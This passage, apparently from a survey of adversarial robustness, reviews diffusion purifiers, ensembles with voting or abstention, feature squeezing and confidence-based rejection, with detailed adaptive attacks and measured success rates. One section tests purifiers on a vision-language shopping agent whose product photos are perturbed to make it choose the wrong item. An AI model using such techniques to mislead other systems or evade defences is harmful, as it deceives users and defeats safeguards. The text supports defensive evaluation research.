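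An attacker can store a few intermediate images and recompute the rest, which gives exact gradients but takes longer. Lee and Kim's surrogate process uses fewer, longer reverse steps for the attack. Some recent purifiers need so few steps that the full gradient fits in memory without either method.

In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, DiffPure with the same classifier keeps 81.45% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, 63.06% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT and full gradients, the test Lee and Kim recommended. The choice of attack alone changes the result by almost 35 points. AutoAttack was a weak test here, as it was for random transforms.

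BPDA, by contrast, fails because its usual stand-in, the identity function, does not resemble a diffusion purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that blurring and JPEG stay close to the identity on clean images, while diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes. Liu and Wei found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were an L2 distance of 1.08 from the clean originals before purification and 3.64 after it. Purification therefore does not recover the original image, contrary to the usual intuition for why it works.

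Wang and colleagues also tested what a better gradient achieves. They crafted perturbations of up to 4/255 on 500 ImageNet-style photographs, using a short diffusion purifier with three denoising steps as a stand-in, and then submitted them to other preprocessors. The attacker had the classifier's weights but never queried the target system. The success rates were:

| Attack | Noise and blur | JPEG | DiffPure |
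|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 32.8% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.8% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| Gradients through the stand-in, with EOT | 96.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% |

BPDA's success rate is fairly close to the better attack's on noise and blur, but only a quarter as high on DiffPure. The last row also means that a defender gains little by keeping the choice of purifier secret, at least when the attacker knows the classifier.

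### Compression and randomness

Liu and Wei distinguish two reasons why a purifier might withstand an attack. It may compress the space of images, which brings nearby images closer together and shrinks the perturbation, or its random noise may stop the attacker from computing a useful gradient. To tell these apart, they fix the random numbers so that the attacker can differentiate through the exact purification applied to the image.

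Most of the apparent robustness came from random noise. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with fresh noise, 59.3% with EOT added, and 23.7% with fixed noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, it was 63.7% under BPDA, 59.0% with EOT added, and 29.5% with fixed noise.

What remains follows the compression rate closely. For a purifier f and a small change η, this is

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

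With noise added up to step 10, the average rate was 0.55 and the purifier kept 0.1% accuracy under attack with fixed noise. At step 100 the rate was 0.23 and accuracy was 23.7%, and at step 150 they were 0.20 and 35.3%. A rate of 0.20 means that a random change to the image reaches the classifier at about a fifth of its original length. Other versions of the reverse process fell on the same curve of accuracy against rate, so the rate can be used to predict robustness without running an attack, and it takes little compute to measure.

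With fresh noise, the random numbers affected the purified image about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. Perturbations computed for two different sets of random numbers had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging with EOT raised the correlation to only 0.17, measured against the best perturbation for the noise actually used.

Liu and Wei count only the robustness measured with fixed noise as genuine and call the rest gradient masking. This seems too strict for a deployed system, because an attacker can rarely predict the defender's next random numbers. Unpredictable noise makes a single attempt harder until someone finds a perturbation that works for most draws of the noise, but it helps much less when the attacker can try again.

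If a perturbed picture fools the system on one purification in ten and the draws are independent, at least one of ten submissions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, accounts for repeated submissions in its scoring. EOT weights every draw equally, even when the purified picture is hard to push into a wrong class. DiffHammer searches for the vulnerable purification paths and concentrates the perturbation on them.

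In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used DiffHammer to attack several purifiers, with 512 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They submitted each adversarial example ten times and reported both the average accuracy and a worst case, in which any mistake in the ten attempts counts as a successful attack. Every purifier lost accuracy sharply, including their own. But DiffHammer isn't the strongest attack in every setting. In the transfer test by Wang and colleagues, it succeeded against DiffPure 47.2% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the simpler attack, and took 5.0 minutes per image instead of 2.3. That test measured how well perturbations carry over to other purifiers, whereas DiffHammer's main strength is attacking a known one.

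### Later purifiers

NADD, the system by Nguyen and colleagues, adds far more noise than DiffPure and then steers the reverse process back towards the input image. At each step it blends the model's own update with a move towards a target, the input image plus a random offset of limited length. The offset matters because the input image may contain the perturbation. If the steering continues to the end, the process rebuilds the perturbation and robust accuracy falls almost to zero, so NADD switches the steering off for the last part.

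On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, NADD kept 71.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best adversarially trained network of the same size kept 63.38%. But NADD kept only 59.52% under PGD with EOT, so its robust accuracy is lower than that network's.

Nguyen and colleagues also claim a record on ImageNet, with 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. The best adversarially trained network in their comparison reached 39.11%, but the eleven RobustBench classifiers that Räber and colleagues tested all kept at least 58.0% under PGD at the same budget. PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack for such classifiers, but probably not by enough to explain the 14-point gap. NADD's clearer advantage is speed. It purifies an ImageNet picture in 1.08 seconds, while the previous best purifier took 47 seconds because it ran the whole diffusion process eight times.

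FlowPure can do without added noise. It trains on pairs of images, with x₀ the attacked version and x₁ the clean one, and learns the direction from one to the other at every point on the straight line between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t) - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\,x_1$$

To purify an image, the system follows the learned direction v_θ from t = 0 to t = 1. This version preserved accuracy on clean images and did best against attackers who knew the classifier but not the purifier. However, its path is deterministic, which makes it easier to attack for someone who knows about the purifier. To defend against such attackers, Collaert and colleagues built a second version that starts from added noise, as DiffPure does, and adds more along the way. It did better than the other purifiers under DiffHammer, though its accuracy also dropped by a large amount.

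### Web pages read by AI agents

Most tests of purifiers use small, single-object pictures. Lin and colleagues used shop pages of 960 by 540 pixels, each showing five products. Their agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, and had to choose the requested product. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose it. That change is visible, but two people recognised the altered products at least as accurately as the clean ones.

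Existing purifiers shrink the input to the size their diffusion model expects, often 256 by 256 pixels. On a separate set of questions about text in photographs, shrinking lowered accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points, while splitting the picture into overlapping tiles and purifying each at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points.

Lin and colleagues first attacked the agent without accounting for the defence, then ran a 60-step adaptive attack through the defence. They computed exact gradients through every denoising step and drew noise twice at each attack step.

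| Defence | Pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion at noise level 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

Divide-and-Conquer applies a noise level of 0.4 to the regions that the agent's model responds to most and 0.2 elsewhere. A stronger variant raises the 0.2 to 0.3, which lowers performance on clean pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. SSNI estimates a suitable noise level for each input, and DiffCAP adds noise until the output of an image encoder meets a stopping rule.

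The diffusion purifiers that added enough noise clearly did better than JPEG and plain noise against both attackers. The 80.8% figure is tentative because it comes from 60 pages and a fairly short attack. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack on 20 pages with three times as many steps and a restart, accuracy fell by another 15 points for diffusion at level 0.2 and by 2.5 points for standard Divide-and-Conquer.

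### What purification leaves for an abstention rule

If the perturbation survives purification, or the reverse process turns one object into another, the classifier confidently mislabels an image that looks clean. An abstention rule therefore needs a signal in addition to confidence to detect that purification has failed.

At the start of FlowPure's path, the learned direction estimates the difference between the clean picture and the submitted one, so its length should be near zero for an ordinary photograph and larger for an attacked one. A system could abstain when this length exceeds a threshold. Collaert and colleagues report near-perfect detection of PGD examples this way when the attacker is unaware of the purifier. An attacker who knows about the purifier can keep the length small by adding it to the attack's loss.

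SSNI's estimated noise level, which is meant to reflect how strongly an input has to be purified, did not work as another signal in the web-page test. The estimate was only about 1% higher on photos with smooth, visible perturbations than on clean photos, so no useful threshold could separate the two.

A simpler rule is to classify the picture before and after purification and abstain if the labels differ. Wang and colleagues' results for DiffPure allow a rough estimate of how often this rule would abstain. Of the clean photographs that the bare classifier labelled correctly, 4.8% got a wrong label after purification, so the rule would reject them. Under PGD aimed only at the classifier, the bare label was always wrong and the purified label was right 94% of the time. The rule would therefore reject at least 94% of these attacks, although returning the purified label would have been correct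 in those cases.

The rule would do much less against Wang and colleagues' better attack, which fooled the bare classifier on 87.6% of images and the purified system on 63.6%. Both labels must therefore have been wrong on at least 51.2% of images, and the rule abstains on those only if the two wrong labels differ. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often they differ, but their attack did not try to make them match. An attacker who knew the rule would aim for the same wrong label from both, and having to fool the bare classifier as well would add little difficulty because it has no defence of its own.

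With a random purifier, the system can also purify a picture several times and abstain when the copies get different labels. This takes more time and reduces coverage. Lin and colleagues found that separate draws disagreed on some clean inputs, and they needed a vote over 20 draws to keep the accuracy loss on text questions to 4.0 points, which takes about 28 seconds per picture at 1.41 seconds per draw. The rule would catch perturbations that work only for some noise draws, but EOT and similar attacks already search for ones that work across many.

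## Ensembles and the rule that members must agree

Purifying one picture several times produces several votes, but they all come from the same classifier. An ensemble collects votes from several classifiers, called its members, which usually differ in their starting weights, training images or architecture. A fail-safe ensemble answers only if at least k of its N members return the same class, and otherwise abstains. With f_j(x) as the label from member j, the votes for class c are

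$$v_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_j(x) = c\}$$

and the system returns c if v_c(x) ≥ k. When k is more than half of N, two classes can never both qualify.

The case for this rule rests on multiplying probabilities. Suppose a perturbation fools each of five members independently with probability 0.2, always into the same wrong class. All five then fail together with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. Suppose also that each member labels 95% of clean images correctly, again independently. The choice of k then has these effects:

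| Votes needed, out of 5 | Attacks that succeed | Clean images answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.67% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 77.4% |

These numbers depend almost entirely on the members failing independently. If 15% of perturbations fool every member at once, the joint failure rate is at least 15%, whatever N is. If each member's individual failure rate is still 20%, it is fooled by about 5.9% of the remaining perturbations. Even if failures on those are independent, they add only 0.00006 percentage points to the 15% when five members must all agree, so adding more members would barely lower the joint failure rate.

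Even this calculation overestimates the ensemble's protection, because it assumes the attacker makes perturbations without using the ensemble, as in a transfer attack. A white-box attacker searches for a perturbation that works on enough members, and needs only one per image.

### Why members make the same mistakes

The usual explanation for transfer is that networks trained on similar images rely on similar patterns in the pixels, so a change that pushes one network towards a wrong label often pushes another the same way. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, note that attacks mostly turn each class into one of a few wrong classes, and that these are similar across different networks. An ensemble that abstains when its members disagree will still give a confident wrong answer if they all make the same mistake.

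A simplified case shows how little similarity between members an attacker needs. Suppose each member's score for the wrong class is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, with weights that are equal in size but differ in sign. An attacker who knows only member A moves every value by ε in the direction that raises A's score. If B's weights have the same sign as A's on 60% of the values, the changes raise B's score on those values and lower it on the other 40%, so B's score moves 20% as far as A's. Random noise of the same size would typically move B's score only about 2% as far.

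An attacker who knows both members can move both scores by 60% of the maximum by changing only the values on which they agree. Even with five members whose signs are unrelated, following the majority sign at each colour value moves each score by an average of 37.5% of the maximum. A budget about 2.7 times as large is therefore enough to move all five scores as far as the original budget could move one. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the example shows why independent errors under random perturbations do not imply safety under a joint attack.

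For real networks, the attacker chooses a wrong class t and minimises the members' summed loss for that class:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} L(\theta_j,\, x+\delta,\, t)$$

Using one target t for all members makes them agree. Summing their losses also focuses the attack on the members that still give t a low probability. With the usual logarithmic loss, each member's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p_j, where p_j is the probability that member j gives to t. This factor is 0.01 for a member at 0.99 and 0.9 for a member at 0.1. The calculation resembles EOT, except that the attacker can sum over a fixed set of members exactly instead of sampling.

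Ensembles have some advantage over single networks. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes earlier tests in which every type of ensemble did better under attack than one classifier, whether the attack followed one member's gradient or the average. The simplified case also suggests an advantage, since an attacker needs a larger perturbation to fool five members than one. The designs below are meant to make that difference large enough to matter.

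### Training members to disagree on altered images

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks together to agree on clean images and disagree on slightly altered ones. With σ_n(x) as the list of class probabilities from member n, and x̃ as the image x plus random noise, the loss is

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \ln \sigma_n^{y}(x) \;+\; \lambda \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{n<m} \sigma_n(\tilde{x})^{\top}\sigma_m(\tilde{x})$$

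The first term rewards predicting the correct label y on the clean image. The second term is the average agreement between pairs of members on the noisy image. If two members both give probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to three classes, their agreement is 0.815. If they put the 0.9 on different classes, it is 0.0925. The loss penalises agreement even on the correct label, to make the members react differently to any change.

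At test time, each member ranks the labels, starting from 0 for the most likely, and the system adds up the ranks for each label. It abstains if the lowest total exceeds a threshold, which was 5 on CIFAR-10. This rule is looser than unanimity, because a label still passes if four members rank it first and the fifth ranks it sixth.

The ensemble rejected 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but 39.2% of images with harmless random noise of up to about 5 levels per colour value. This is a serious cost for a camera in poor light. Bagnall and colleagues also attacked it with repeated gradient steps and a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. The last column here follows from their figures:

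| What the white-box attack optimised | Rejected | Correct, among answers | Wrong answers, among all attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label only | 48.8% | 2.0% | 50% |
| Wrong label, with agreement at weight 0.27 | 27.1% | 32.2% | 49% |
| Wrong label and agreement equally | 7.9% | 59.4% | 37% |

Adding an agreement term to the attack sharply reduced rejections but did not produce more wrong answers, probably because the term rewards any shared label, including the correct one, and so partly pushed the members back toward the right answer. Targeting one wrong class for all five members would avoid this conflict, so a good attack can probably achieve well over 50%.

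A different test gives clearer evidence of shared errors. Under an attack designed to produce a very confident wrong label, without taking the ensemble into account, accuracy fell to 9.6% and the system rejected only 7.0% of the images. At least 83% therefore got a wrong answer that enough members supported. The average L2 change was 3.3, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and Bagnall and colleagues consider it very high. Even so, the members didn't disagree on the altered images as they were supposed to. Training had penalised agreement only under random noise, which rarely points in the directions that an attack uses.

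### Specialists that know only some of the classes

In 2017, Abbasi and Gagné proposed making ensemble members differ by training them to recognise different classes. The version by Abbasi and colleagues first attacks an ordinary network and records which wrong labels each class tends to receive. For each class, it then divides all the classes into those common wrong labels and the rest, and trains a specialist on each group. Ten classes give up to 20 specialists, and a generalist trained on all ten classes brings the number of members, M, to 21.

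Each class belongs to exactly one group in each of the ten splits, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If a class gets all 11 votes, the system averages the probabilities from those 11 members, and confidence is normally high. Otherwise it averages all 21, including members that can't vote for the leading class, and confidence falls. The system abstains when confidence is 0.5 or lower.

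The limit on confidence under disagreement comes from counting votes. If no class gets its full number of votes, the leading class has m < M/2 + 1/2 of them. Each of its voters contributes a probability of at most 1, and the proof treats the contribution from all other members as negligible. The average is therefore at most

$$\frac{m}{M} < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2M}$$

or about 0.524 for 21 members. Since m is a whole number, it can't exceed 10, which gives a tighter limit of 10/21, or 0.476, and puts disagreement safely below the threshold.

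But the other members' contribution may not be negligible. If ten members give the leading class a probability of 1 and the other 11 give it 0.1, the average is 0.529 and the system answers. An attacker can also fool all 11 relevant members, and then the limit does not apply. The result describes how averaging behaves once members disagree, so it doesn't guarantee that an attack will make them disagree.

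The specialists did help against attacks crafted on a separate network. Under a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, they mislabeled 25.66% of the images without rejecting them, compared with 36.59% for five ordinary networks and 59.37% for one. But they also misclassified or needlessly rejected 21.25% of clean images, compared with 18.5% for the five ordinary networks and 12.11% for the single one.

Abbasi and colleagues expected white-box attacks to be difficult because the specialists' gradients point towards different wrong classes. The strongest attack they tested on CIFAR-10 succeeded 34.20% of the time against the specialists, compared with 93.93% against the single network, but it took only ten small steps, too few to show much about robustness. In another test, they crafted examples on one specialist ensemble and submitted them to a second. The second rejected 74 of 100 attacked digits,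 and some of the 26 it accepted were distorted enough to mislead a person.

### Comparing an image with simplified copies

Feature squeezing gets several opinions from a single network by showing it simplified versions of the same picture. One version has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other has passed through a median filter, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The network classifies the original and both copies. If s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the three lists of class probabilities, the system abstains when the largest difference between any pair exceeds a threshold T:

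$$\max_{i,j}\; \|s_i - s_j\|_1 > T$$

If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original image and 0.3 and 0.7 on a copy, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, out of a possible 2. The threshold for handwritten digits was about 0.31, so the system would abstain. This test is stricter than comparing labels before and after purification, because it can reject an image when the label stays the same but the confidence changes.

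*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reports detection accuracy of 98.80% on digits and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 when comparing predictions on just the original image and a smoothed copy. The original paper, *Feature Squeezing* (2017), limits its claim to attackers unaware of the defence.

### Attacking combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked feature squeezing, the 2017 specialist ensemble, and a combination of three separately designed detectors that rejects an image if any of them flags it. For each dataset they drew 100 test images and kept those that the network labelled correctly. Their attack looks for the smallest L2 change that works. For the specialists it minimises

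$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j:\,t\in U_j} J(F_j(x'),t)$$

where F_j is a member, U_j is the set of classes it knows, J is a penalty for not predicting the target t, and c balances the two aims. The sum includes only members that can vote for t, because fooling the others is unnecessary.

The attack on feature squeezing used the gradients of the original and smoothed versions of the image. Rounding the colours removes the gradient, so the attack left the colour-rounded version out of the gradient calculation, but the final image still had to pass the full three-way comparison. The attack on the detectors used the highest of the three alarm scores and treated "adversarial" as an extra class to avoid.

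The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image, and the attack on the detectors also worked. The remaining question is how much larger the perturbations had to be:

| Defence | Images | Average L2 change, no defence | Average L2 change, with defence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.4 times |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 | 2.8 times |
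| Specialists | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 | 1.8 times |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 1.6 times |

The agreement signals failed completely. Every relevant specialist voted for the attacker's label, which gave the wrong answer the highest possible confidence. On CIFAR-10, the average difference between versions in feature squeezing was 0.168 for attacked images and 0.225 for clean ones, so the attacked images looked more trustworthy.

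He and colleagues describe the perturbations as small, and on CIFAR-10 they were hard to see. But the average perturbation for feature squeezing was 0.601, above the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so a test at that budget might have left it some robust accuracy. A better attack would probably have needed a smaller perturbation. Fooling the colour-level reduction alone had seemed to require a change of 0.945, but an image that passes the full comparison will almost always fool that component too, so the attack on the single component had missed much smaller perturbations.

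To find out why combining the detectors gained so little, He and colleagues made examples that evade one detector and tried them on the other two. The detectors came from Gong, Metzen, Feinman and their respective colleagues:

| Made to evade | Also evade Gong | Also evade Metzen | Also evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

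The first two detectors are networks trained to recognise attacks, one from the image itself and the other from the classifier's inner layers. Feinman's detector checks whether the last inner layer's output is unusual compared with its output for clean images. Although this method is very different, nearly every attack that evaded either of the others also evaded it. Transfer alone would have beaten all three detectors at most 51% of the time. The joint attack beat all three every time, with a change to the image only slightly larger than beating the strongest single detector required.

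### Diversity by training and by selection

Later designs tried to reduce shared errors directly. In 2019, Pang and colleagues introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, which trains the members together and rewards them for making different predictions. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, the reward combines the logarithm of a diversity measure with the ensemble's entropy, which is high when its predicted probabilities are spread over many classes. If the members differ, a perturbation made on a substitute network should fool fewer of them.

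With error-correcting output codes, each member is trained on a different yes-or-no task, such as whether the object belongs to a certain group of classes. The members' outputs form a string of bits. Every class has its own codeword, and the system returns the class whose codeword is closest to that string. If every pair of codewords differs in at least three places, one wrong bit can't change the result. Verma and Swami applied this idea to adversarial examples in 2019.

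*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined both approaches. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) concludes from this and from the work of He and colleagues that most ensemble defences, including the 2019 codes, are vulnerable to adaptive attacks. It also reports that codes whose members were fully independent networks withstood adaptive attacks to some extent. Using independent networks removes one source of shared error, since members that share layers can fail together when an attack corrupts those layers.

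The 2020 paper also leaves open how abstention would affect its results. If the system returned a class only when every bit matched its codeword, and rejected the image otherwise, attacks could not succeed more often, because any wrong answer it returned would also be wrong under the closest-codeword rule. But the system would also reject more clean images. Robust accuracy with rejection could therefore go up or down, depending on which effect is larger.

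Other designs rely on choosing the members well. *ATHENA* (2020) trains each member on images changed by a different transformation and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. It argues that two or three transformations can't cover every attack, but many varied ones can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, choose members that respond very differently to inputs the models get wrong, and combine them with checks on denoised copies of the image. They report high success against eleven standard attacks, but they crafted the attacks on the protected model. An attacker who knew about the other members could target them as well.

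Majority voting can fail even without that step. In an example from *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019), three members with different filters classified a handwritten zero. Two of six attacks defeated the vote by fooling most of the members.

A larger ensemble can use a statistical test to decide when the vote is too close. Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, trained 50 networks. For digits, each network had its own set of 1,100 training images. Their system counts the votes for the two leading classes and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a vote of 33 to 17 gives a probability of 3.3%, so the system answers. A vote of 32 to 18 gives 6.5%, so it abstains. With only five members, the system would always abstain, because even a 5 to 0 vote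 gives 6.25%.

The test treats votes as independent coin tosses. If a perturbation fools all 50 members in the same way, the vote is 50 to 0 and the test returns near certainty. Liang and Samavi tried attacks on one randomly chosen member and attacks that superimposed perturbations made for several members. Superimposing is probably weaker than optimising one perturbation against all the members together, because perturbations made separately may partly cancel out. Liang and Samavi's approach also adds noise to the input to obtain a proved guarantee. Voting over noisy copies belongs to a separate family of defences.

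### A full case: Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble mostly out of a single network. They first tested ten ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. Averaging the networks' scores was more robust to small perturbations than using any one network, but robust accuracy fell to about 0% for perturbations of 8/255. Their own design changes the input, the choice of members and the way of combining scores.

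The input consists of four copies of the picture, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side and then enlarged again. With d_i as the reduced size and n₁ and n₂ as random noise, each copy is

$$x_i = \text{upscale}\big(\text{downscale}(x, d_i) + n_1\big) + n_2$$

The system also shifts each copy randomly by up to three pixels, which imitates the small movements of the human eye. It slightly changes each copy's contrast and colour, then stacks all four copies and passes the stack to the network.

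The members are simple classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car, most earlier layers still respond as they would to a dog. An attack on an early, middle or late layer mostly affects the layers near it. These results suggested that a single network contains members with largely separate weaknesses.

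Averaging their scores would let one very confident member decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore combine them with CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one member:

1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so its favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any member now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median across the members, or the third-highest value when the members are layers of one network.
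4. Return the class with the highest result.

Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat has fooled one of three equally good members. The rows below are members and the columns are the scores for cat, dog and frog. The first arrow is step 1 and the second is step 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&3&1\\4&1&1\\1&2&15\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}0&-2&-4\\0&-3&-3\\-14&-13&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}0&0&-4\\0&-1&-3\\-14&-11&0\end{pmatrix}$$

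The medians are 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −3 for frog, so CrossMax returns cat. Averaging the original scores gives 3.3, 2.0 and 5.7, which would have made frog the answer. But if the attacker also raises the second member's frog score from 1 to 5, the medians become −1, −2 and 0, and frog wins. CrossMax stops one member from dominating, but it can't correct a mistake that most members share.

Combining three of these layered ensembles gave 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, on 128 and 512 images. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench at the time had 42.67%. With some adversarial training, their figures rose to 78.13% and 51.28%, which would have topped RobustBench on both datasets. They also noted that attacks on the model produced changes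 people could recognise, such as features of the target class, and took this as a sign of real robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that these tests had suffered from gradient masking. In one check, they replaced the network's last layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should then have succeeded on every image, but it succeeded on only 60%. Plots of the loss also showed many sharp spikes, caused mostly by the random changes to the input.

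They trained single layered ensembles with the released code, because the larger models were not public, and attacked them in stages. Each figure is the average of ten runs on 100 images at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
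| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attacker's largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for the perturbation. CrossMax takes its result for each class from a single layer, and that layer can change whenever the scores change, so the gradient is a poor guide to the next step. The plain average changes more smoothly and uses all the layers. The attacker then submits the finished image to the real system, which still uses CrossMax. The attack's success suggests that the layers' weaknesses were not separate, because perturbations found this way should otherwise have transferred badly.

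The second adapted attack used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It started at three times the permitted budget, then dropped to twice and finally to the budget itself, so that it could find a promising direction before the limit applied. With only 100 test images, the final accuracies could easily be off by a few points, but that error is small compared with the drop from 61.8% to 10.9%.

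The first version of this evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but Fort could not reproduce this result and found a serious error in the code, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran PGD in several rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. With 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, far more than the defence was claimed to withstand.

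The attackers acknowledged the mistake, thanked Fort and published the corrected figures above. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program. A bug like this makes a defence look worse than it is, so researchers need to check attacks as well as defences.

Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that uses all 54 layers, under his own adaptive attack within the correct budget. The 13.6% came from a different model and a different attack, so the two results don't conflict. He also argues that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model that an attacked image of a house showed a road and one of a sea showed a mountain. Two selected images are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations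 were recognisable. Still, a classifier should change its label when a perturbation turns one object into another, so part of the remaining error may come from a budget that allows such changes.

Zhang and colleagues grant that the design has uses beyond resisting attacks, including interpreting and visualising models, generating images in a controllable way and making adversarial examples that transfer to large models that read both text and images. The design also kept some robust accuracy, unlike an undefended network. They dispute the claim that its robustness is high, and note that recognisable perturbations had already appeared with an earlier defence, ME-Net, whose robustness was weak.

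Ensemble everything everywhere always answers, so it cannot fail safely. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that disagreement between layers could indicate that someone has altered the image, but they did not test a rule that abstains when layers disagree. They consider detecting the alteration an easier goal than classifying the image correctly. Early layers are less accurate even on clean images, so requiring every layer to agree would wrongly reject many of them. The attack through the plain average already pushes many layers towards the wrong class together, and an attacker who knew the rule could add a penalty for each layer that still disagreed.

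## Rejecting inputs when confidence is low

A system with only one network has no votes to compare, but it can still abstain when a score κ(x) computed from that network falls below the threshold θ.

Setting the threshold takes nothing but clean images. For a false rejection rate of 5%, the designer runs the network on, say, 1,000 clean images that it did not train on and sorts their scores. A threshold equal to the 51st-lowest score rejects the 50 images below it. With n images, a target rate α and κ₍ᵢ₎ as the i-th lowest score, the rule is

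$$\theta = \kappa_{(\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor + 1)}$$

Choosing θ this way needs no labels, unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which picks θ to limit the error rate. With 1,000 images, the true false rejection rate is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of the 5% target. This estimate and their guarantee both hold only for clean images.

### What the score measures

The commonest score is the network's own confidence. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, z_i for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

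$$\kappa(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves this score unchanged, so it ignores how large the logits are overall. The energy score keeps that information:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (2, −1, −2) both give a confidence of 0.94, but their energies are −4.07 and −2.07. Familiar images tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy, so the system rejects images whose energy is too high.

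Other scores use the network's features, meaning the outputs of a hidden layer. Feinman's detector, which the combination of three detectors in the previous section included, compares the features h(x) of an image labelled t with those of the training images X_t that have the same label:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is high when many training images lie nearby, and σ sets how near they have to be. The Mahalanobis distance is an alternative that takes less computation. It measures how far the features lie from the class average, adjusted for how much they normally vary in each direction.

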